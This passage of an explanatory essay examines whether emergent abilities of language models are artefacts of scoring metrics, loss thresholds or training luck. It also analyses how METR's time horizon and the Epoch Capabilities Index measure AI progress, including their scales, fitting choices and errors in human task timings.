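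Some of the jumps may also be due to chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics and 10 model families, which makes nearly 90,000 combinations. (The paper's figure of about a million appears to be a slip.) With that many combinations, a few would probably look like jumps even if nothing unusual had happened.

The survey also rescored some of LaMDA's multiple-choice results using the Brier score. The score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives the options and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so lower is better. The jumps disappeared, although Berti and colleagues note that the rescoring covered only three tasks, one of which hadn't shown a jump before.

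Finally, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo set out to produce jumps in vision models, where they knew of no earlier reports. They trained small networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. But when they measured the share of images with an error below a chosen cut-off, the larger networks seemed to gain the ability to reconstruct images suddenly. They got similar results by requiring networks to classify several handwritten characters in a row without a mistake.

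The vision experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that this happened in any particular language model. The paper leaves open the possibility that some emergent abilities are real.

### What a change of metric can refute

People in this debate conflate three claims about an emergent ability: that it appears sharply, that nobody could have predicted it, and that it reflects a change inside the model.

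Switching to a finer metric can show that a model's outputs changed gradually rather than sharply, but it can't refute a sharp rise in the share of answers that are right. Berti and colleagues complain that the charts from the larger GPT-3 tests use a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look modest. That axis is suitable for checking whether accuracy falls geometrically with length, but they are right that the rise in whole-answer accuracy remains.

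Predictability is harder to establish, because someone would have to extrapolate the finer measure from smaller models and correctly predict a larger model's whole-answer score before testing it. The GPT-3 experiment explained the scores of existing models. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* quotes the computer scientist Tianshi Li, who points out that the explanation doesn't let us predict which metrics will improve abruptly, or when. She concludes that the abilities are "still unpredictable".

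Many researchers care more about whether abilities can be predicted than about the shape of the curve. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei puts the difficulty of extrapolating from smaller models first among the reasons why emergence matters. Prediction also matters for safety, because a developer would like to know whether a model will have a dangerous ability before training it.

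Extrapolation has gone wrong before. Wei and colleagues describe a test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suggested that the architecture or training method might be the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later succeeded without the major architectural changes they had proposed.

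Rescoring provides little evidence about whether something changed suddenly inside a model. The outputs could improve gradually while the internal change is sudden, or the reverse. If the jump disappears under a finer metric, there is one less reason to believe in a sudden internal change, but one could still have happened.

### Partial credit and useful answers

Token edit distance can be a poor measure of how wrong an answer is. Berti and colleagues use the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724. If each digit is a token, a model that answers 2724 is one edit away from being correct but off by 7,000. Conversely, if the right answer is 10,000, a model that answers 9,999 is off by 1 but needs five edits.

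This would be a serious problem if we used edit distance to judge calculators, but it matters less when testing whether small models have learned anything about addition, because a model that gets three digits out of four right is clearly doing better than chance. Still, a smooth curve for token edits doesn't guarantee a smooth curve for the size of the numerical error, which would need a separate check.

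Berti and colleagues also cite tasks, such as identifying chemical elements and translating French into English, where Wei and colleagues found sharp improvements even with partial credit. The translation result used BLEU, a metric that compares short sequences of words in the output and a reference translation. An appendix to the paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo shows that BLEU can itself produce sharp jumps, even though it gives partial credit. It multiplies the match rates for sequences of different lengths, usually up to four words, so a zero for any length makes the whole score zero. Even a perfect three-word translation can score zero, because it contains no four-word sequence.

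A more basic objection is that users often need the whole answer to be right. According to Quanta Magazine, Wei argues that only the right answer matters in arithmetic, so the original reports of emergence were sound. Someone adding up invoices needs every digit of the total to be correct. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo accept that the best metric depends on what people want, and recommend using enough test questions if that metric is all-or-nothing.

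I think both measures are needed, because a customer deciding whether to rely on a model should look at whole answers, while a developer trying to notice early progress should look at tokens. A user may also need longer answers than the benchmark scores. A model that gets 80% of sums right would get a whole page of ten right only 11% of the time, if its errors were independent. To someone who needs the whole page, the ability might seem to emerge one or two models later than it does on the benchmark. Smooth progress per token can still cause a sudden change in what people use a model for.

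### Thresholds in training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, changed the horizontal axis rather than the vertical one, plotting test scores against a model's average loss on its training text instead of its size. One reason is that size alone is a poor guide to ability. For example, Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, after training on more text and better-filtered data.

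In one study, researchers trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, and tested versions saved during training on 12 datasets in English and Chinese. Models of different sizes scored about the same when they had the same loss. On eight datasets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, made up of exam questions and mathematical word problems, the models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

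The researchers then rescored the exam questions with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The threshold remained under both. The Brier score improved before the loss reached 2.2, but only towards 0.75, the score for giving each of four options a probability of 25%. The models were becoming less confident in their wrong answers without learning which answers were right, which shows that a smooth early improvement in a continuous metric isn't always progress on the task.

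This is the best pre-2025 evidence against the idea that the metric explains everything. But scores rose gradually once the loss had passed the threshold, so the curve bends rather than jumps. The value of 2.2 also has no general meaning, because loss depends on the training text and on how the software divides it into tokens. Models with different training data therefore aren't directly comparable. Berti and colleagues cite later work by Elhady and colleagues, who found two models with matching perplexity, a measure based on loss, but very different abilities.

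### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Compounding over tokens can't explain a jump on a multiple-choice test if the model answers in a single token. The usual explanation is that accuracy gives no credit until the right option becomes more probable than the others. On a question with two options, a model gets no credit for giving the right one a probability of 49% and full credit for 51%. But if the right option overtook the others at a different model size on each question, the average score would still rise gradually. The score jumps only if this happens at about the same size on many questions.

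In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how closely a model's score on each individual question followed the amount of computation used to train it. They used five families of models and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, and repeated the measurement at each stage of the calculation that turns a model's raw probabilities into an accuracy score.

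The calculation starts with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, out of everything it could write. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, this value had a correlation above 0.75 with the amount of computation used in training for about 90% of questions. The next step considers only the options listed in the question and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, which reduced the share of questions with such a high correlation to about 40%. Converting the rescaled probabilities into accuracy lowered the share further, while converting them into a Brier score made little difference.

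The relationship weakens because the score now also depends on the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.4. If it divides the other 0.6 equally among three wrong options, each gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it gives nearly all of it to one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. Larger models tend to give more probability to both the right option and the plausible wrong ones. For a given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude.

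In 2023, switching from accuracy to the Brier score had made LaMDA's jumps disappear. But later work led by Schaeffer and Koyejo found that the Brier score doesn't restore the lost connection with training computation, so a metric can be continuous without being predictable. This may also help explain why a threshold remained in the experiments by Du and colleagues, since their Brier score also depends on the probabilities assigned to the wrong options.

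The study measured correlations, not forecasts, and it looked at individual questions. Averages may be easier to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues cite a claim by Gadre and colleagues that results pooled over dozens of benchmarks follow clearer trends. But such an average is of little use to someone who wants to know whether a model will acquire one particular ability.

### Looking for changes inside the model

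Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that emergence concerns changes in a network's internal dynamics, which debates about metrics and loss thresholds overlook. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell set a more specific test in 2025, according to Berti and colleagues. Under this test, researchers should call an ability emergent only if they can identify a simpler internal mechanism that explains the behaviour without reference to the network's individual weights. They can't identify such a mechanism from a score curve, whatever its shape. Researchers have found candidate mechanisms for a few abilities, but most of the 137 on Wei's list remain untested.

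*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports a sudden change in a very small model. A phase transition is an abrupt change in the state of a system, like water freezing. Hong and Hong trained a network with 3.6 million parameters to write one character at a time in the style of Shakespeare, and repeated the training five times. At intervals, they generated text and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text. After about 230 to 250 passes through training, several measures changed together, although the loss curve showed nothing unusual. The average length of correct words began to rise from about 1.5 characters to 2.5, the variety of incorrect words peaked and then collapsed, and the spacing of correct words became more regular.

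The paper presents these as continuous measures that avoid the problem with whole-answer scoring. I'm not convinced, because they all depend on first sorting words into correct and incorrect, and a word counts as correct only if all its letters are right. If accuracy per character rose steadily, three-letter words would still start to appear later than one-letter words, much as correct answers to long sums appear later than correct answers to short ones. Agreement between the measures is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they all use the same sorting. The text generation may add another threshold. The paper describes it as greedy, meaning that the model always writes the most likely next character, so a gradual shift in the probabilities can change the output abruptly.

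The study also follows one model through training rather than comparing models of different sizes. Hong and Hong say they didn't connect the changes in the text to anything inside the network. Rescoring the same text by character would be informative.

Gu and colleagues, whose work Berti and colleagues summarise, avoid the sorting problem. They trained models on a mixture of web pages and invented biographies, and found that the models abruptly began to memorise the biographies as model size or the share of biographies increased. The transition was visible in the loss on held-out text, a continuous measure. This is stronger evidence of a real threshold in learning, though it concerns memorising facts rather than arithmetic or reasoning.

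### The question in 2026

Researchers still disagree about whether emergent abilities are sudden. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) introduces them as abilities that appear suddenly above a certain model size, then presents the objection that the metric may create the effect. The most informative recent work examines how much the result depends on luck in training, which neither side had tested.

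Training a language model involves random choices, such as the starting values of its parameters and the order of the data. A typical chart of ability against size includes only one trained model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025, revised February 2026), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small models hundreds of times at each size with different random choices. In one experiment, they trained 200 models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

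At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, and so did the average accuracy within the successful group, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A chart of one model per size could show either a sudden jump or a steady rise, depending on which group each model was in.

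All-or-nothing scoring could create two groups by itself, because small differences in accuracy per token become large ones over 40 digits. So the researchers also used a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer, and still found two groups. They got a similar result with two existing models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, after resetting part of each network and training it further on a mixture of exam questions and news. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the smaller model's 80 retrained versions split into two groups under both accuracy and a continuous loss measure.

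The second experiment is clearer evidence of a split in learning how to answer in the required format than of a split in knowledge. The failing group scored near 0%, well below the 25% that guessing would give, because those models hadn't learned the format. Many of the models in the other group scored close to 25%.

The addition results still make it hard to argue that every jump is an effect of scoring. They also count against the idea that models acquire each ability at a fixed size, because some models succeeded at addition as soon as they had three layers, well before most did. It may be possible to predict the chance of success without being able to predict whether a particular model will succeed.

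An average over many models can hide large differences between them. If 40% of models at some size score 95% and the rest score zero, the average is 38%, a score that no individual model gets. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 analysis by Sun and Wang that covered more than 5,000 entries on a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. But the models differed in design and training, so even if each family had improved suddenly, the jumps could have come at different sizes and averaged out into a gradual curve.

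The published curves for GPT-3 and LaMDA don't show whether a training run was lucky or typical. Marking the old answers again wouldn't help, because each came from a model trained only once. Repeating the training many times would help, but Zhao, Qin and colleagues consider that too expensive for large models, so they used small and partly reset ones.

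## Measuring AI progress in human working time

METR's time horizon expresses an AI's results on a set of tasks as a length of human working time, and it has risen exponentially. The Epoch Capabilities Index, another popular measure of AI progress, has risen more linearly, although the two cover many of the same AI systems. The difference comes largely from their units.

### How METR builds a time horizon

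The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which used about 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest 66 are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names. Most of the others take between a minute and 30 hours. A typical one, writing a program that converts data from one format to another, takes a person 56 minutes. Seven of the tasks are machine learning research problems that take about eight hours each.

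METR timed professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity as they attempted the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, lasting 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no such timings.

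Each AI then attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. How long the AI itself takes plays no part. METR fits a curve to the results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here t is the human time of a task and p is the AI's chance of completing it. The fit finds the two numbers h and β that best match the AI's record. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is 0.5, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For any other success rate q, the horizon is

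h(1/q − 1)^(1/β),

which makes the 80% horizon h(1/4)^(1/β). An AI with a 50% horizon of one hour and a β of 0.86, for example, has an 80% horizon of 12 minutes and completes 20% of five-hour tasks.

Rearranging the formula gives the odds of success, p/(1 − p), as (h/t)^β. Doubling h therefore multiplies the odds on every task by the same amount, 2^β, or about 1.8 for this AI. If its horizon doubles three times, from one hour to eight, its success rate on one-hour tasks rises from 50% to 64%, 77% and then 86%. The same improvement looks much larger when measured in hours than when measured as a success rate.

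Kwa and colleagues tested 12 leading models released between 2019 and 2025. The 50% horizon was 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 and 110 minutes for its o3. Over the whole period, this horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter and doubled every 204 days. The similar doubling times support the trend less than they appear to because, as Thomas Kwa explains in a January 2026 note for METR, both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve and so aren't independent estimates.

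By early 2026, METR had few tasks long enough to show where the best models' limits were. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported in an update that AI abilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, and the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. The AIs did worse on work that requires judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

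### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure can show how fast AI is improving, although a doubling time appears to do so. The argument rests on a distinction between kinds of scale.

An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, equal differences also represent equal amounts. Celsius is an interval scale because going from 1°C to 2°C is the same amount of warming as going from 2°C to 3°C. But 2°C isn't twice as hot as 1°C, because the zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale has a true zero, so one value can be twice another, as with length or temperature in kelvins.

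Saying that progress is speeding up requires at least an interval scale, and saying that ability has doubled requires a ratio scale. Working time is a ratio scale, since eight hours is twice four, but that doesn't make it a ratio scale for ability. If one pupil gets six out of ten answers right on a maths test and another gets four, the first has 50% more right answers, but it doesn't follow that they are 50% better at maths. The test suggests which pupil is better but can't show by how much.

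The same limitation affects technical claims. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) describes an estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models on an index called AECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. This ratio is meaningful only if a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the index. If points near the top were easier to gain, steady progress would look like acceleration.

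### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group, built its index to combine many benchmarks into one number. It covers about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, though a typical model has results on only a minority of them. Its central formula, leaving out adjustments for guessing and faulty questions, is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best match all the known scores at once.

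This is almost METR's formula, with the logarithm of the horizon, log h, in place of capability, C, and log t in place of difficulty. The main difference is that Epoch AI estimates difficulty from the AIs' scores, whereas METR times people doing the tasks. A constant monthly increase gives a straight line when Epoch AI plots C, but an exponential when METR plots h in hours, because the constant increase is in log h. Lewis regards the two charts as essentially the same, with different vertical axes.

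The straight line isn't necessarily the true picture. The index's zero and unit are arbitrary. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an early version and scores 150 on the current one because Epoch AI changed the scale. The intervals also depend on the assumed shape of σ. With α at 1, raising a score from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability, and raising it from 50% to 88% counts as two. Lewis points out that replacing σ with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits the benchmark scores about as well and would give different intervals.

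### Six percentage points per doubling

Lewis also compared METR's horizons with a much cruder measure, the share of METR's tasks that each AI completes. The logarithm of the horizon rises almost linearly with this score, and the horizon doubles for every 6 percentage points. An AI that improves from 50% to 80% therefore doubles its horizon five times, a 32-fold increase. This might suggest that the exponential trend is only an ordinary benchmark score expressed in different units.

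The spread of METR's tasks accounts for most of the relationship between an AI's time horizon and its success rate. The tasks take humans from one second to 30 hours, a factor of 108,000, or 16.7 doublings. If METR had spaced its tasks evenly over those doublings, each doubling would contain 6% of them. An AI that completed every task up to its horizon and none beyond it would gain 6 percentage points each time its horizon doubled.

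The straight line in the raw score depends on how many tasks of each length METR happened to include. If METR had spaced its tasks evenly by the hour, from zero to 30 hours, the same AI would gain about 3 points when its horizon went from one hour to two, and 27 points when it went from eight hours to 16. Its raw score would then rise exponentially too, until it approached 100%. The horizon is the better measure in this respect, because it would be the same with either set of tasks.

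The relabelling argument fails in its simplest form because METR measured human times separately from AI scores, and the two could have been related in some other way. Lewis accepts this and relies instead on an explanation of why human time would produce exponentials in general.

### Human time and difficulty

The explanation is that the time a person needs grows exponentially with the difficulty of the task. Write d for difficulty and a for the person's ability, and suppose that

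t = e^(k(d − a)),

where k is a positive constant. Suppose also that the difficulty an AI can handle half the time rises by the same amount, v, every month. Its horizon is then multiplied by e^(kv) each month, and the doubling time is ln(2)/(kv) months. The AI's progress is linear on the scale of difficulty and exponential in human time, and its doubling time mixes a fact about the AI (v) with a fact about people (k).

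Several findings support the part of this argument that concerns people. Psychologists who study how long people take to answer test questions find that the times roughly follow a lognormal distribution, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. They often model ability as something that multiplies or divides a person's time. Kwa and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave outside contractors some of METR's internal programming tasks. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, though few would conclude that the maintainers were more capable by the same factor.

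Under the formula, the ability of the people METR timed doesn't affect the trend. If they had all been ten times faster at every task, every horizon would be a tenth as long, but the doubling time would be the same.

Lewis also argues that treating ability as proportional to the horizon leads to an absurd conclusion. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so the step between them would be larger than all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. But the same is true whenever a quantity more than doubles, so the example mostly restates what exponential growth means. It also depends on two noisy estimates. On the 80% horizon, the step was only 40% as large as everything before it. Still, the example shows that hardly anybody who quotes the horizon believes that ability is proportional to it.

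The formula and the example don't establish that AI progress is really linear. We can measure difficulty, d, only through human times and test scores, and if we define it as human time, the same data show exponential progress. Lewis treats the choice between the two descriptions as a matter of interpretative taste.

### Reasons to keep human time

One advantage of human time over an abstract capability score is that data can show it to be a poor measure, as has happened in some fields. On METR's original tasks, log human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in the AIs' average success rates. By contrast, OpenAI found that the price of freelance programming jobs, which should be a fair guide to the hours they take, didn't correlate with its models' success. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) cites other work that found only weak relationships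 between human time and AI success on questions about videos and on a broad range of office tasks, so a horizon in hours would mean little for such tasks.

METR's method doesn't force the horizon to double at regular intervals. Nguyen and Fithian note that the fit doesn't use the AIs' release dates, which appear only when someone draws the chart. The horizons could have risen in a straight line or levelled off. Nguyen and Fithian call the exponential growth "entirely empirical" and don't challenge it.

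The other advantage is that hours of work mean something to an employer. Kwa describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. Doubling the length of tasks an AI can do has at least some connection with money, unlike a rise from 145 to 150 on an index.

The connection is loose, though. Kwa warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work people can hand over, because some work needs a success rate of 98% or more, and an AI that needs half as many corrections will probably need harder ones. The horizon also varies between kinds of work, and is 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen than for software. For research inside AI companies, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the horizons at an 80% success rate projected from METR's chart at 33 times OpenAI's own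 figure. Lewis mentions METR's studies of programmers, in which AI went from making them about 20% slower to making them about 20% faster while the horizon rose from one hour to five.

There is good evidence that the software tasks AI completes with a 50% success rate are doubling in length, measured in the time they take humans, which is a clear unit. Concluding that AI is becoming exponentially more capable also requires assuming that ability is proportional to human time, and there is little evidence for that.

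### Equal multiples and unequal advances

A cautious reader might count doublings of the horizon instead of hours, treating each doubling as an equal step, as it appears on METR's usual logarithmic chart. This would be right if each doubling of human time made tasks harder for AI by the same amount, and Nguyen and Fithian tested whether it does.

Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. METR assumes that each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds of success by a fixed amount. They replaced that straight line with a flexible curve, f, that never falls but can be steep in some places and flat in others. All the AIs share this curve, which converts human time into difficulty for AI.

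The curve is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take a person half an hour are hardly more difficult for AIs than tasks that take two minutes. A small improvement is therefore enough to raise an AI's horizon from near the bottom of that range to the top. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of human time adds 0.1 units of difficulty in the flat region and 1 unit elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 would then require an improvement of 0.33 units, while raising it from 30 minutes to five hours would require 3.3 units, even though both are tenfold increases, or 3.3 doublings.

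To check whether the bend was real, they fitted the curve to some families of tasks and used it to predict results on others. On all 12 of their accuracy measures, it predicted better on average than the best of METR's own versions. The gains came mostly from AIs of the GPT-4 era, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of the new horizons fall outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest AIs, the old and new curves are nearly the same, so the correction changes the earlier part of the trend more than its latest points.

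Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's ability directly on the difficulty scale, without converting it back into human time. After they stretched and shifted this scale to match METR's chart, the abilities matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and visibly better than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR's straight-line fit seems to have produced a good measure of ability that isn't quite a measure of human time. This supports part of Lewis's view, that one can redraw METR's exponential as steady growth on a scale built from the AIs' own successes and failures and lose almost nothing. The new scale still depends on the shape of σ, so it doesn't establish how large the steps really are.

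The curve may have other flat regions. Nguyen and Fithian warn that there is no reason to expect tasks longer than 30 hours to continue the straight line. A month-long project might be a series of week-long ones with little added difficulty, or it might require some skill that short tasks don't test. METR's November update now covers longer tasks, where how much a doubling means depends on a part of the curve that Nguyen and Fithian's data didn't reach.

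### When fewer failures lower the horizon

METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so results on very short tasks affect estimates for very long ones. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry changed every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

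The last two rows of this table follow from the horizons above them.

| | Real record | Short failures removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 12 hours | 9 hours |
| 80% horizon | about 70 minutes | just over 2 hours |
| Predicted success, 1-minute tasks | 98% | 99.7% |
| Predicted success, 30-hour tasks | 37% | 24% |

The fitting method scores each curve by the probability it gives to the observed results, with heavy penalties for confident mistakes. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails tasks that should be trivial. A steep curve would give each of those failures a chance of perhaps 0.3%, so a handful of them is enough to rule it out. The best fit is a shallower curve, on which easy tasks fail a little more often. Because the slope parameter is the same along the whole curve, a shallower curve also predicts more success on very long tasks and reaches 50% at a longer task length. Failures on long tasks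 would normally correct this, but METR had few tasks near 30 hours and none above.

Removing the short failures makes the curve steeper. The new curve is higher than the old one for tasks of up to about five and a half hours and lower for longer tasks, which is why the two horizons moved in opposite directions. The edit had a large effect on the 50% horizon only for Opus 4.6, the AI closest to the end of the test.

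Barry tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the data, including some that allow for occasional slips on easy tasks, some that give all AIs the same slope, and one that uses the Weibull survival curve. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The shared-slope version predicted unseen tasks best. METR had also corrected a mistake in its procedure that month, which cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%.

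The choice of tasks matters even more. When Barry left out the tasks that METR has published, about 15% of the set, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a few research problems on which the model had done very well. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on them, and Barry suspects the drop only shows how much a handful of tasks can matter. He considers the mix of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

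These problems make any single horizon unreliable, particularly for the newest AI. They matter less for the long-run trend, because the trend from GPT-2 to o3 covers almost 12 doublings and an error of a factor of two is only one.

### Errors in the human times

The times are also uncertain. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. METR (2026) reports that people had been timed on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the unit is least reliable for the long tasks used to measure the newest AIs.

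Random errors of this kind don't cancel out. The longest recorded times are probably that long partly because someone overestimated them, so an AI that completes those tasks appears to have a longer horizon than it should. To estimate this effect, Barry added more random errors to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to times with no errors. This reduced the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. He stresses that the method is rough, and he can't rule out a reduction anywhere between 0% and 60%.

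Other errors would affect all the tasks alike. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in human completion times and for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out. Including the failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Yet in every variation the doubling time changed by less than 10%. Multiplying every task time by the same number shifts the whole trend line up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope.

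The slope changes only if the error grows or shrinks with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests this could have happened because METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which the public data can't test. The times recorded for those tasks would then be shorter than most people would need, and the horizon would have grown faster than the chart indicates. Kwa replies to this sort of worry that the task lengths span a roughly 10,000-fold range. That is about 13 doublings, so if the longest tasks were wrong by a factor of two relative to the shortest, the long-run doubling time would change by only about 8%.

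The reply works less well for claims about the last year or two. Over a period in which the horizon doubled three times, the same factor-of-two error equals one of the three doublings. Kwa acknowledges that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025, since most of its long tasks had no human timings.

The definition of human time may strongly affect how fast AI appears to improve. In the original study, Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems with estimates of how long each would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. The horizon again grew exponentially, but it doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for models from the same year on METR's tasks. They suggest that this is because the estimates understate how long outside contractors need for the easier problems. If so,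 the ratio between the times for hard and easy problems is larger on the SWE-bench scale, and the same improvement in an AI counts as more doublings. The tasks also differ, so the unit may not explain the whole gap.

### A possible seam in 2024

Horizons appear to have grown faster from about 2024. The Epoch Capabilities Index also starts to rise faster at about the same time. Many people see the two as independent measures of the same acceleration, but Lewis suspects that both have a fault in the same place.

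METR's original scale joins separate sets of tasks end to end. Single-step tasks of under a minute make up roughly the first 25% of the total score, and longer software tasks make up nearly all the rest. The raw score starts to rise faster at about the point where AIs finish the short tasks and move on to the long ones. Kwa and colleagues had already noticed that success rates jump at this boundary instead of following the curve.

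Compounding could produce such a bend even if AI improved at a constant pace. An AI that raises its success rate on single steps from 98% to 99% gains one percentage point on single-step tasks, but on tasks where 50 steps must all succeed, it goes from 36% to 61%. Longer tasks would then show larger differences between AIs than short ones, and a steadily improving AI would go from failing to passing them in less time. Lewis thinks this would also explain Barry's puzzle about Opus 4.6. A fit with a single slope has to compromise between a gentle curve for short tasks and a steep one for long tasks. Once the failures on short tasks are gone, the fit can follow the steep curve.

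The index may have a similar problem. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, just as companies released models trained to reason at length before answering. By Lewis's calculation, the new benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. A bend in both charts could result from researchers starting to test reasoning models on reasoning tasks.

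The evidence doesn't show whether the acceleration is real or comes from a seam. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML. Lewis thinks WeirdML's trend doesn't bend because it is a single benchmark with no seam. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on WeirdML's format, which gives models no outside tools, and notes that it has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models. Both explanations fit the result. Lewis calls the case for a seam "far from conclusive", since benchmarks could have become sharper while AI progress also sped up.

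One could test the idea by giving old and new models a single set of tasks that separates them equally sharply at every task length. METR's January 2026 update enlarged the set but didn't retest models from before 2023, so METR couldn't compare growth over the whole period. The November update added another group of long tasks at the top of the scale. If the new tasks separate models more sharply than the older tasks do, steady progress could look like another acceleration where the new tasks begin.

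## Whether agents fail at a steady rate during a task

Agents succeed less often on METR's tasks when the tasks take humans longer. One explanation is that a longer task offers more chances to go wrong. In that case, the shape of the decline might show whether the later hours of a task are riskier than the earlier ones. But METR records only whether each run passed or failed at the end, so any claim about the hazard, meaning the risk of failure at a given point in a task, is an inference. Researchers using much the same data have variously inferred that the hazard stays constant, falls or rises during a task.

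### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest answer, that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human time. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/T),

where T is the half-life, the exposure over which half of all runs fail. The half-life equals the 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a two-hour half-life completes 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks.

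Ord's explanation is that a long task is a series of subtasks and the agent has to succeed at all of them. The subtasks need not be equal, as long as the risk of failing during a stretch of work depends only on how long that work would take a person. A one-hour task is then exactly as risky as six ten-minute tasks in a row. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would have only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

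Taken literally, the explanation implies that agents rarely recover from a failed subtask. *Failure as a Process* found that coding agents often recover from errors, so the explanation's subtasks must be the ones where a mistake is hard to undo.

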